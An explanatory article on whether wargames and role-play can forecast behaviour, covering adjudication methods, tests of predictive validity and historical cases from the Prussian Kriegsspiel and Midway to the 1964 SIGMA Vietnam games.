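# Wargames and role-play as ways to forecast behaviour

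## What wargames and role-play are, and what it means for them to predict

A wargame is an exercise in which opposing players make decisions in a described conflict and a person or system decides the results. A role-play is an exercise in which people take assigned roles and act out what those persons would say and do. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and test plans, and governments and companies use them to rehearse disasters, negotiations and business moves. Role-play is common in law, psychology and hiring. The two overlap, since many wargames have a player speak as a particular minister or general. The main difference is that role-players usually settle the outcome among themselves, while a wargame needs a procedure for deciding the effects of the players' orders.

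Official definitions of a wargame differ in wording but centre on players' decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a model of warfare in which players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions. The US military's definition, which appears in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also involves people making decisions and responding to the consequences. This emphasis on decisions separates wargames from military exercises, in which real troops and equipment move, and from computer simulations, which can run from start to finish without anyone making a decision. The definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires the players to be human, but researchers who use language models (AI systems trained to produce text) as players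 generally still use the name "wargame", because the scenario, moves and rulings remain.

### One dispute, played twice

Suppose two countries, Arvia and Belmar, both claim a fishing ground called the Tern Bank. Forty Belmari trawlers work there. Arvia has announced that from 1 May its coastguard will seize any it finds. The company that insures the trawlers wants to know what Belmar will do by that date and lists four possibilities: Belmar calls the trawlers home, leaves them there unprotected, sends warships to escort them, or signs an agreement to share the catch.

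For a role-play, the insurer recruits four people, two for each country. Each player first reads a role, such as Arvia's fisheries minister or the head of Belmar's trawler owners, because a role affects how people read the facts. The players then read a description of the situation, about a page long, that covers the parties' goals, their history and the issue to decide. Armstrong (2001) recommends this order in *Role Playing*. The insurer tells the players to improvise but stay in role. Armstrong found too little research to say whether players should act as they themselves would in that position or as they think the real person would, and suggests running some sessions each way.

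The pairs confer separately and then meet across a table. Arvia offers a third of the catch, while Belmar wants half and mentions its frigates. Time runs out before they agree, and each player writes down alone what the parties decided or would have decided with more time. Three write that Belmar sends escorts, and the fourth thinks the parties would have agreed within another hour. The insurer records the session as "escorts" and notes the dissent. Forecasters who use the joint decision this way call the method simulated interaction, and experiments have measured its accuracy.

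A wargame of the same dispute can start where the talks failed. The scenario now includes a chart of the Bank, six Arvian patrol boats, two Belmari frigates and a weather forecast, and each move covers six hours. The two sides sit in separate rooms and know only what their own ships could see. Each side moves by handing in orders. Belmar holds both frigates five miles off to avoid provoking anyone, and Arvia sends four boats to board the southernmost trawler.

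At this point the game needs adjudication, the ruling on what follows from the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods:

- Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules. A table might give the boarding a 60% chance with the frigates at that distance; a ten-sided die comes up four, and Arvia has the trawler.
- Free adjudication relies on an umpire's judgement. A retired coastguard officer might decide that the crew would cut their nets and run.
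- Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the table and lets the umpire change or overrule the result.
- Consensual adjudication leaves the ruling to the players and umpires together.

The players hear each result and write new orders. After four moves Arvia holds two trawlers, a collision has damaged a patrol boat, and Belmar's players ask for talks.

### Four things a game may predict

The insurer now has a decision from one exercise and a day of events at sea from the other. These could support several different forecasts, and each needs its own test.

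| What the game predicts | Forecast for the Tern Bank | Observation that would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical outcomes: who wins, with what losses | If the ships meet, Arvia seizes two trawlers in a day | The ships meet and the count is different |
| Decisions: what a party will choose | Belmar sends escorts by 1 May | Belmar takes one of the other three options |
| Conditional responses: what B does if A does X | If Arvia seizes trawlers, Belmar asks for talks | Arvia seizes trawlers and Belmar does not ask |
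| The range of possibilities | The dispute ends in a way that some session produced | It ends in a way that no session produced |

Forecasts of physical outcomes depend heavily on the adjudication. The seizure in the example came from a 60% chance in a table, and if that figure is wrong, so is the count of lost trawlers, however sensibly the players behaved. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, gives some weight to the outcome of a rigidly adjudicated game if its rules represent reality well, but denies that a freely adjudicated game can show who would win. The umpires in a freely adjudicated game often know what situation the sponsor needs next and work backwards to events that would produce it.

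A decision is easier to check, as long as the options do not overlap. For example, Belmar might send a single unarmed inspection vessel, so the insurer should have decided in advance whether that counts as an escort. Armstrong recommends giving players a list of options when the options are obvious and leaving the choice open when they are not, because a list could then leave out the decision the real parties make.

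A party to a dispute most wants conditional forecasts. Before ordering a seizure, Arvia's government would like to know how Belmar would respond. But a conditional forecast can be tested only if the condition comes true. If Arvia's ministers read the game report and call off the seizures, nobody finds out whether the report was right. Organisers can partly address this by fixing Arvia's move themselves, with a seizure in half the sessions and restraint in the rest, and comparing Belmar's replies. The comparison shows how players respond, but not whether a government would respond in the same way.

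The case for using games to find new possibilities comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. However rigorous the analysis, he wrote in an essay excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent in the next room can supply some of them. In one session, Belmar's players might sell the trawlers to owners in a third country, so that any seizure would draw in another government. The insurer had not thought of that, and it is worth knowing even if it is unlikely. But a forecast of this kind is hard to prove wrong, because a long enough list will contain almost anything. A fair test would also check whether the list was short enough to plan around, and whether people thinking about the dispute without a game would have come up with the same items.

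The British and NATO handbooks both state that wargames are not predictive. By this, the UK Ministry of Defence means that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Rubel allows that games have some predictive value, because someone who has learned from a game which causes tend to lead to which effects should make better choices than someone who is guessing. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer for policymakers, says the main value of games lies in understanding why players chose as they did. People who run games have long disputed whether any of this amounts to evidence about real conflicts.

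### Checking a forecast

Predictive validity is the degree to which results inside an exercise match what happens outside it. Wargamers often use "validity" to mean something else. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) adopted a working definition under which a game is valid if its objectives suit gaming, the play follows the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts it. The Tern Bank game could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about Belmar. A realistic game can also predict badly, because players may lose their tempers just as real ministers would and then make different choices from them.

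Armstrong measures a role-play's predictive validity by the share of forecasts from its sessions that match the real decision. If six of ten Tern Bank sessions end in escorts, and Belmar does send escorts, the score is 60%.

The lowest standard for judging a score of 60% is the chance rate, the share of correct forecasts expected from picking at random among the listed options. With four options, it is 25%. This is a weak standard because it depends on which options are listed. If someone added a fifth option that no government would take, such as Belmar giving Arvia its whole coastline, the chance rate would drop to 20% and the role-play would look better without being any more accurate.

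A more demanding test compares role-play with another method the insurer could have used. The usual choice is unaided judgement, in which a forecaster reads about a situation and decides what seems likely. Armstrong lists others, including looking up similar past cases, asking the parties what they intend, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. Past cases can be surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose that seven in ten fishing disputes of this type end in an agreement to share the catch. A forecaster who always answers "agreement", without reading about Arvia or Belmar, will be right about 70% of the time. A role-play method that averaged 60% over the same disputes would be well above chance but of no use to the insurer. The other forecasters also need the same facts and options as the role-players, or the comparison will partly measure who had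 the better briefing.

The forecast should be on record before the event. After ten sessions the insurer has so many notes that some will resemble whatever Belmar does. Writing down the options, the probability of each and the date for judging them prevents the insurer from choosing the matching note afterwards and calling it the forecast. In July 1982 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed Armstrong's role-play forecast about a labour dispute in American football while the outcome was still open.

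Most of the research that Armstrong reviewed used the quicker method of studying past conflicts, with names disguised so that players would not recognise the conflicts. Researchers may pick conflicts because they ended surprisingly, which makes expert judgement look worse than it is. Even with disguised names, whoever writes the briefing knows the ending and may unintentionally stress the facts that led to it. Armstrong suggests having two people write separate descriptions to guard against slanted wording, and this helps somewhat here too.

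### One session is one draw

The first role-play of the Tern Bank ended in escorts, but with four different people at the table it might have ended in an agreement. Each session is one of many that the same briefing could have produced, so we can infer little from it about how the others would have ended.

If an outcome never appears in a handful of sessions, that is weak evidence that it cannot happen. If the outcome has probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, then the probability that *n* sessions all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if an agreement has a probability of 30%, a single session misses it 70% of the time, five sessions all miss it about 17% of the time, and ten all miss it about 3% of the time. If the probability is only 5%, ten sessions all miss the outcome about 60% of the time, and the insurer would need 59 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing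 it at least once.

Estimating a probability from a few sessions is also imprecise. In Armstrong's example, an offer to a union leads to a strike in four of five sessions, so the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. But if the true chance were 50%, four or more of five sessions would still end in a strike about 19% of the time. With ten sessions, eight or more would end in a strike about 5% of the time. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five using each of two descriptions, and more if the results differ widely. Adding players to a session does not increase the sample size, because they all report on the same conversation.

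Most professional wargames are played only once, according to Rubel, who describes a classroom game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one because five rolls in a row each came up with a one-in-five result. The odds against such a run are about 3,000 to 1. Over a thousand games it would stand out as a rarity, but when a game is played once, its outcome is the only result available. A panellist quoted in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) said that a good game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future". The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* recommends reporting the range of possible outcomes and how often each might occur, which is difficult when the game is too expensive to repeat.

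Running a game many times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a bias that the players share. Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because nobody dies and they don't have to live with what happens after the game. If that is true of the people playing Belmar, even a thousand sessions will overestimate the chance of escorts. The real dispute also happens only once, so if the role-plays give escorts a 60% chance and Belmar signs an agreement instead, that doesn't refute the forecast. Testing whether events forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time requires a whole set of conflicts.

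The evidence on how well games and role-play meet these standards includes case histories of military games, comparisons of professional games with the wars they depicted, and controlled experiments that compare role-play with other forecasting methods. Laboratory, jury and hiring studies compare acted behaviour with real behaviour. More recently, researchers have run wargames repeatedly as experiments and have used language models as players.

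## Military wargames from Prussia to the Second World War

Armies and navies have the longest history of wargaming, and people often cite their best-known games when arguing about whether games predict. These games forecast different kinds of things, and some have much better records than others of what the players expected before the fighting began.

### The Prussian Kriegsspiel

The modern military wargame began in Prussia as the *Kriegsspiel*, German for "war game". Georg Leopold von Reiswitz, a Prussian official, built one in 1812 on a large table with movable squares of terrain, and the king sponsored it. In 1824 his son, a young artillery officer, replaced the table with an ordinary military map and added dice. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes both versions.

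The map and the blocks representing troops were both at a scale of 1:8,000, so a unit covered as much ground as it would in the field. An umpire told each side its situation, its forces and its mission, and the teams went to separate rooms. Each move covered two minutes of fighting. The teams handed in written orders, the umpire moved the blocks, and each team learned only what its troops could have seen. When units fought, the umpire consulted a table that gave losses by the type and number of troops, the range and the terrain, and a throw of the dice decided the exact result. The umpire could also refuse an order that real troops could not have carried out. After the game everyone discussed the players' decisions. The Prussian chief of staff, Karl von Müffling, was bored when he first saw the game, but by the end he promised to recommend it to the whole army, as Caffrey (2000) recounts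 in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*.

The casualty tables were based on measurements. Wintjes (2015), in *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, traces the 1824 figures to weapons data that the Prussian general Gerhard von Scharnhorst published in 1813. Wintjes counts at least 16 sets of rules by the end of the century, as designers tried to keep up with new rifles and guns. Because a casualty table forecasts physical outcomes, it can be checked against real battles. In 1883, W. R. Livermore, a US Army engineer, compared the German tables with losses in the American Civil War and in Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71. He found that real losses were usually higher and adjusted his own tables.

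General William T. Sherman, then head of the US Army, refused to adopt Livermore's game because he thought wargames treated men as blocks of wood, when real soldiers feel fear and depend on their leaders. German officers had a similar worry. In 1873 Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the war against France, gave the example of three platoons attacking two across open ground. By the time the attackers reach the defenders' position, they have lost a third of their men, so the numbers are equal and the table gives them a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this unrealistic, because the attackers' morale would have suffered long before. He wanted the umpire to reassess the attack after each stage and lower the attackers' odds as their morale fell.

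Meckel's method probably made a slow game slower. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian staff officer, dropped the dice and tables. The umpire decided who had won each fight and explained why in the discussion afterwards. This "free" Kriegsspiel was quicker to play, but it depended heavily on the umpire. The first umpires had fought in real battles, and Caffrey notes that their successors could not judge results with the same authority. Rank also affected the games. Kaiser Wilhelm II liked to take part, everyone wanted to be on his team, and his team always won. Errors in an umpire's judgement were also harder to measure than errors in a casualty table, which Livermore had been able to measure.

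Other countries took up the practice after Prussia defeated France in 1871. Meckel advised the Japanese army's general staff from 1885 to 1888. Wong, a US Marine officer, reports in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* that Japanese naval officers credited games with part of their success against Russia in 1904–05. In the United States, the retired naval officer William McCarty Little lectured on wargaming in 1887 and ran a game in 1889 at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. According to Caffrey, the college has held wargames every year since.

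### The Pacific war at Newport

Between the world wars, officers at Newport played more than 300 wargames. By Wong's count, about 150 dealt with strategy across a whole theatre, and all but nine of those concerned a war with Japan. Players moved miniature ships across large charts while umpires worked out the results from tables. Directors sometimes made the two sides change places and carry out each other's plans.

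Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, had studied at the Naval War College in Newport in 1922–23. He returned to speak there on 10 October 1960, according to the archive's record of his *Address to NWC* (1960). He said that so many people had played the war with Japan at the college, in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". An article for the Australian Army, *Moulding War's Thinking*, quotes the remark with its one exception, the kamikaze attacks in which Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into ships.

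Nimitz's remark cannot be literally true. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the American fleet at anchor, even though US forces had practised defending the harbour in the 1930s. The long range of Japanese torpedoes was another damaging surprise, in the battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, detects "a degree of hyperbole" in the remark. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, the historian Craig Symonds makes the weaker claim that the games had "anticipated at some level" everything Nimitz met except the kamikazes.

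The softer version, that the games together covered most of what happened, is easier to defend but is a weak claim. If each of roughly 140 strategy games about Japan had only a 2% chance of including a particular event, and the games were independent, the chance that at least one included it would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 94%. The Newport faculty also widened the range by giving Japan different strengths and weaknesses in each game, so it would be surprising if the games had not covered most of what happened. The kamikaze attacks are more informative, because Nimitz named them as something two decades of games had missed.

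Nimitz made some more specific forecasts in his 1923 thesis, 18 years before the United States and Japan went to war. He argued that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to seize bases on the way or refuel at sea. He also thought it quite possible that Japan, once completely cut off, would stop resisting before the United States had to fight on Japanese soil. The war broadly followed this course. American forces advanced from island to island, and Japan surrendered before the planned invasion of its main islands, though only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. We can't tell how much of his forecast came from the games and how much from studying a map.

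A game in 1933 had a more direct effect on policy. Students spent the last month of each year's course on a "Big Game", in which they usually played out some or all of the navy's plan for fighting Japan. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the naval historian Norman Friedman writes that the evaluator's comments on the 1933 game led the head of the navy to revise that plan, and that the navy carried out the new version in 1943–45. This is weak evidence that the game could predict events, because the navy itself worked to make the plan happen.

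Many historians think that the games mattered mainly as training. Another essay for the Hoover Institution calls Nimitz's remark part of a "myth" and argues that the games' real influence was on the generation of officers who played them. Wong agrees that the games did not reveal the exact forces and tactics that defeated Japan. According to *Moulding War's Thinking*, the faculty kept changing the Japanese fleet so that students who asked earlier graduates for tips would get contradictory answers and have to learn how to discover an opponent's strengths during play. These imaginary fleets did not need to match the real one to be useful for training, though most of them would have been mistakes if the games had been meant as forecasts.

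In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that gaming made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the US Navy's transformation between the wars. His Hoover essay compares Newport with Britain's Royal Naval College, whose students in the 1930s played one game and heard one lecture on naval aviation. He considers the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air generally undistinguished. The comparison gives some support to the training explanation, but the two navies also had different aircraft, budgets and enemies. Within the US Navy, so many admirals had studied at Newport that there is hardly an untrained group to compare them with.

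### Japan's Total War Research Institute

In the summer of 1941 a group of Japanese players correctly forecast that their country would lose a war with the United States. They belonged to the Total War Research Institute, which the Japanese cabinet had set up the year before. The Institute brought together promising young civil servants, military officers and company employees, and each took a post in a mock cabinet. Together they worked through what a war would do to Japan's supplies of oil, steel and shipping. They expected early victories followed by a long war that Japan could not sustain.

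The Institute reached this conclusion in late August, more than three months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, according to *Momentum to War* (2026), a history post on the blog Friar Musings. A companion post, *October 1941* (2026), adds that senior officials formally received the report. Participants later recalled that Hideki Tojo, then army minister and soon to be prime minister, heard their findings and replied that real wars do not unfold like desk exercises.

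The forecast was written down, specific and right, but it may not have needed a game. In *Reflection by Prime Minister*, which his office published in October 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba says that the Akimaru Agency, a research group in the Army Ministry, had also predicted defeat. Friar Musings reports that estimates by the War Ministry and by army intelligence were similar to the Institute's. The prediction of early victories was not unusual either. A history by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, shows that when the country's leaders met on 25 October, they also expected the opening operations to succeed, but did not know whether Japan could endure a long war afterwards.

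Ishiba asks why the leaders went ahead when they knew how difficult the war would be. Part of the answer may be that, by his account, Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, compared the war to risky surgery on a gravely ill patient. Nagano said the government expected the nation to perish if it did not fight, and thought it might perish even if it did. For someone who reasoned this way, a forecast of defeat was not enough to rule out war, because backing down looked ruinous too.

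The exercise would have done worse as a forecast of what Japan's leaders would decide, because the mock cabinet opposed the war and the real cabinet, which could draw on similar estimates, chose it. Simulated interaction, which treats the players' decision as a prediction of the real one, would therefore have given the wrong answer. The players had the ministers' titles, but they did not have to answer to the army or defend years of policy in China.

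### The rehearsal for Midway

In early May 1942 Japanese naval commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse, in a wargame, an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto hoped the attack would draw out the American aircraft carriers so that his fleet could destroy them. His chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, was the head umpire. The game has become the standard example of commanders overruling a result they did not like.

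Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, describes two separate interventions, which retellings often run together:

- The player commanding the American side brought his carriers in earlier than expected and struck the Japanese carriers from the flank, badly damaging them. An umpire declared the move impossible, moved the American carriers away and replayed the turn, although the player pleaded with him in tears.
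- American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese fleet. Another umpire, Masatake Okumiya, ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank.

The real battle took place a month later. The Americans had decoded Japanese radio messages, and their carriers were waiting. The Americans sank all four carriers in the Japanese striking force. Hanson judges that their attack came at essentially the same time and place as the one the umpire had ruled out.

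Ugaki's ruling on the bombers is the more famous of the two interventions, but also the easier to defend. Wong cites the wargaming specialist Peter Perla, who points out that B-17s, the type of bomber involved, had attacked the Japanese carriers several times without a single hit. They missed again at Midway, so Ugaki's correction probably made the game more accurate. Perla thinks the Japanese failed by ignoring the question the game had raised of what to do about an ambush.

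They gave it some attention. After the game, Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet appeared while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. Minoru Genda, the carrier force's air officer, answered with a slogan that roughly means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto then told the force's commander, Chuichi Nagumo, to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes, for this situation. But the order was only verbal, and the written plan hardly changed. Nagumo departed from the order during the battle.

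The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. Much of it comes from a postwar book by Okumiya, whose ruling Ugaki had overturned, and another officer, Mitsuo Fuchida. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully accuse Fuchida of deliberately misrepresenting events. Hanson replies that the disputed passages mostly concern the battle, not the game, but he accepts that the record is incomplete and that the Japanese witnesses may have had mixed motives. The details also vary between accounts. For example, Hanson identifies the damaged carrier that rejoined the game for its later stages as the *Akagi* in one passage and the *Kaga* in another.

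Genda told American interrogators after the war that the officer playing the American commander had been too cautious, because he did not bring his fleet out for a decisive battle, and that this may have misled the Japanese about how Americans thought. This is hard to reconcile with the account that the same player ambushed the Japanese carriers. The two accounts may describe different stages of the game, but without a full record nobody can be sure. Ugaki wrote his diary entry closer to the events, but still after the defeat. In it he regrets that the staff had not studied what to do if enemy aircraft appeared on the flank, a possibility he says had worried him greatly.

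Yamamoto's staff had responded very differently to a game eight months earlier. When they rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor in September 1941, the American side's patrols found the Japanese fleet, blunted both waves of the attack and sank two carriers. The planners changed the route so that the fleet approached from the north and made its final run at night. When they replayed the attack, it succeeded, with three American carriers destroyed or badly damaged in harbour and one Japanese carrier lost. The real attack also succeeded, but the American carriers were not in port and the Japanese carriers escaped without damage. The first game's forecast of failure was never tested, because the planners had abandoned that plan.

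### Britain's Western Approaches Tactical Unit

In early 1942 the Royal Navy used games to work out how German submarines, or U-boats, were attacking Atlantic convoys. The U-boats were sinking merchant ships at night, often without the escorting warships seeing them. The navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool under Gilbert Roberts, an officer whom tuberculosis had forced to retire before the war. Most of his staff were young members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens.

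The game took place on a floor marked out as a stretch of ocean. Officers playing the escort captains stood behind screens and looked through small openings, so they saw only what they could have seen from a ship. They wrote down their orders, and the Wrens moved the models and chalked each vessel's track on the floor. Afterwards the players could come out and see where the U-boat had been.

The unit's best-known finding came from replaying a convoy battle from December 1941. Escort captains generally assumed that U-boats fired from outside the convoy, so after an attack they raced outwards to search. Roberts and the Wrens could not reconcile this with the sinking of a ship in the middle of the convoy. The sinking made sense if the U-boat had come up from behind on the surface, slipped between the columns of merchant ships, fired at close range and dived while the convoy passed overhead.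 The unit devised a countermove called "Raspberry" in which the escorts searched around and behind the convoy. Admiral Percy Noble, who commanded the Western Approaches, watched a demonstration and had the tactic sent to the escorts.

The inference about the U-boats was correct, as the German captain Otto Kretschmer had begun firing from inside convoys in 1940. But Kretschmer had been a British prisoner since March 1941, so the navy might have learned this without a game. The unit has a better claim than most to have influenced events, because it turned its conclusion into written instructions that escorts used. About 5,000 officers had taken its courses by the end of the war. It is much harder to say how many ships this saved, because the escorts also gained better radar, more aircraft and more decoded German messages at the same time.

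### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Counting the successes and failures among these games would not reliably show how often wargames are right, since historians know about the games partly because of what happened afterwards. Hanson chose Midway because a real battle had followed the game and enough sources survived. He notes that armed forces keep their war plans secret and that campaign histories usually say little about the games behind them.

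The resulting distortion can be large. Suppose an army plays 200 games and 60 of them (30%) forecast correctly. If historians cover half of the correct games but only one in twenty of the others, readers will learn of 30 successes and 7 failures and conclude that games are right about 81% of the time. Spectacular failures can also attract attention. Few people would know about Ugaki's ruling if Japan had won at Midway.

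Adding more famous cases would not solve this. Before Germany invaded France in 1940, for example, an intelligence officer named Ulrich Liss played the French commander in a series of games and responded slowly to an attack through the Ardennes forest. According to Wong, this helped persuade the German army's chief of staff to put the main attack there, and the real French and British commanders were also slow to respond. Liss's forecast was correct, but it is well known because the invasion succeeded, and we don't know how many other officers misjudged the opponents they played.

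When a wargame leads planners to cancel an operation, its forecast cannot be tested. In February 1942 the Japanese navy gamed an offensive against the British in India, got poor results and dropped the idea. It is therefore unknown whether the offensive would have ended in defeat or victory.

A match between a game and a later war can also mean little. Wintjes reports that in 1847 officers in Berlin gamed a war between Prussia and Austria, and the two countries went to war in 1866. But Austria was Prussia's obvious rival, and a scenario is a forecast only if someone says how likely it is and by when. Matches with the Newport games also mean little, because those games covered so many versions of a Pacific war that some were bound to resemble the real one.

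The outcome of a war is not a reliable guide to the quality of the wargames played before it. Hanson quotes the writer Thomas Allen, who observed that the losers of the Second World War had taken gaming far more seriously than the winners. Hanson fairly objects that Allen confuses correlation with causation, but the same objection applies equally to the claim that the Newport games won the war in the Pacific.

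To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to choose games without knowing how well they had matched later events, and have records of what each one indicated before the war. Researchers have compared some later professional games with real wars more systematically. Rule books and files from the Newport games survive, as Friedman explained in a Hoover Institution webinar, so a similar comparison may be possible there. A historian could draw 30 games at random and score each one against what happened between 1941 and 1945.

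## Cold War crisis games and the dispute over what they prove

After the Second World War, American analysts began to use games to study crises in which governments threaten each other but may never fight. In these political-military games, teams play governments and the main question is what they decide, whereas in a battle game the players command forces and the main question is who wins. As in other wargames, the teams sit in separate rooms and hand in written moves, but a move might be a speech or a secret offer as well as an air strike. A control group acts as umpire, speaks for every country and public that has no team, and introduces new events. Casualty tables can't determine whether an ally will lose its nerve, so the control group usually relies on its own judgement.

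Germany held an early game of this kind in 1929. Erich von Manstein, then a staff officer and later a field marshal, wanted soldiers and diplomats to rehearse a conflict with Poland together. Foreign ministry officials played the ministers of both countries and the League of Nations. By Manstein's later account, the man playing Poland's minister invented so many German provocations that his German counterpart could not answer. As a forecast, the game reversed the roles, since Germany invented Polish provocations in 1939 as a pretext for invading Poland. But it gave German officials practice in facing accusations they had not prepared for.

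The Cold War suited crisis games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the early research, points out that the two superpowers mattered so much that a control group could play everyone else. Crises were also short enough for the top leaders to make the decisions, and nuclear weapons made earlier wars a doubtful guide.

### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, each built a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted to quantify politics and psychology for use in game theory. The social scientists thought this merely hid the designer's judgements inside the numbers. They gave their players a detailed, realistic world and let them argue freely.

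*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the games in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who represented an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both.

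*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. This explanation is plausible, but the two games differed in their players and rules as well as their realism. To separate these causes, RAND would have had to put mathematicians into the social scientists' game and social scientists into the mathematicians' game.

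Davison also reported that players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in lectures and publications usually became as cautious in the game as the governments they had criticised. This is one person's recollection, but it conflicts with Rubel's observation that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders. The direction of the bias may depend on the game, so a forecaster can't correct for it just by assuming that real leaders will be calmer.

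The superpowers never used nuclear weapons against each other, so the social scientists' game looks like the better forecast, though nobody could have known in 1955 which of the two games to believe. The mathematicians never found a satisfactory way to put human behaviour into their equations, and it was the social scientists' format that spread to universities and the State Department.

### The Pentagon plays Vietnam

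Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten games on Southeast Asia under the name SIGMA. The two best known took place in 1964, when the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the threat of bombing would make the North call off the guerrillas, because its leaders now had factories to protect. Many civilian officials favoured "graduated pressure", which meant starting with limited air strikes and increasing them until the North gave in.

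SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April. The archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. The CIA officer Harold Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, recalls that the players were working-level, mostly ranked from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, and included intelligence officers.

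More senior officials also took part. In *War Games*, a letter accepting the Pentagon's invitation, Helms (1964) wrote that John McCone, the CIA's director, expected to join a "Senior Policy Team" on the Blue side. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, also accepted a place (*Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor*, 1964).

Blue bombed the North, and Red kept fighting in the South. Control also added a contest for world opinion. In the scenario, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in July 1964 and showed the United Nations photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. Ford writes that by the end, the North had taken heavy punishment and was still increasing its military pressure on the South. Blue could widen the war and risk bringing in China, or start to back down and lose prestige. At the closing discussion, Curtis LeMay, the head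 of the Air Force, furiously said the game had been rigged.

The Pentagon repeated the exercise in September as SIGMA II-64, with senior officials as the main players. General Earle Wheeler, the country's most senior military officer, led the team playing North Vietnam. An extract from the game was read out at the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024). In it, American aircraft strike the North on 2 April 1965. Two weeks later, the game's controllers report that Viet Cong attacks have increased and that the North shows no sign of halting its offensive. The North Vietnam team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. According to Kempster's *Los Angeles Times* report, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985), the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse position than ever.

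The United States began its real bombing campaign on 2 March 1965, and marines landed at Da Nang, on South Vietnam's coast, six days later. Hanoi refused to give in and sent large army units south. American troop numbers eventually passed 500,000 as opposition to the war grew at home. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and the North captured Saigon, the South's capital, in 1975.

### Did the games foretell the war?

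Modern accounts often treat the SIGMA games as prophecy. Schneider and Ganz write in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024) that the series repeatedly predicted a costly quagmire. Opening the Hoover Institution panel, Ganz credited the games with "almost clairvoyant accuracy" about the start of the bombing, the landing at Da Nang, the deployment of 500,000 troops and the protests. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

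The strongest forecast from the two 1964 Sigma games was that if the United States bombed North Vietnam in gradual steps, Hanoi would keep fighting and send more troops. In both games, the Red team playing Hanoi did this. The United States later did bomb in gradual steps, and Hanoi responded as Red had. Few games have had a conditional forecast tested so directly.

But analysts had reached the same conclusion without a game. In February and March 1964 a group under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks studying Rostow's plan. According to Ford, they concluded that bombing would not bring Hanoi to negotiate and that the North would respond to escalation by escalating too. The game was no more accurate on this point than a good desk study. It was also not an independent check, because Johnson addressed his group's report to William Sullivan, a State Department colleague,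 on 19 March, and Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel that Sullivan played on the Red team in the game, held less than three weeks later.

The matching dates are much less impressive. On 7 September 1964 a White House meeting agreed that air attacks on North Vietnam would probably have to begin early in the new year. Anyone who knew this could have written a scenario that month with bombing in the spring of 1965. The April game had American bombs killing civilians by July 1964, months before the real campaign, and included a speech by Ho Chi Minh in New York that never happened. A fair assessment of the games' accuracy would have to count misses like these.

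The troop figure is hard to trace. In a Hoover Institution (2024) podcast, Schneider says the first 1964 game forecast more than 500,000 troops, but none of the passages that Schneider and Ganz quote from the game reports contains that number. In an extract read at the panel, the American team proposes about 250,000 men in July 1965, and 500,000 appears only as an alternative for the audience to vote on.

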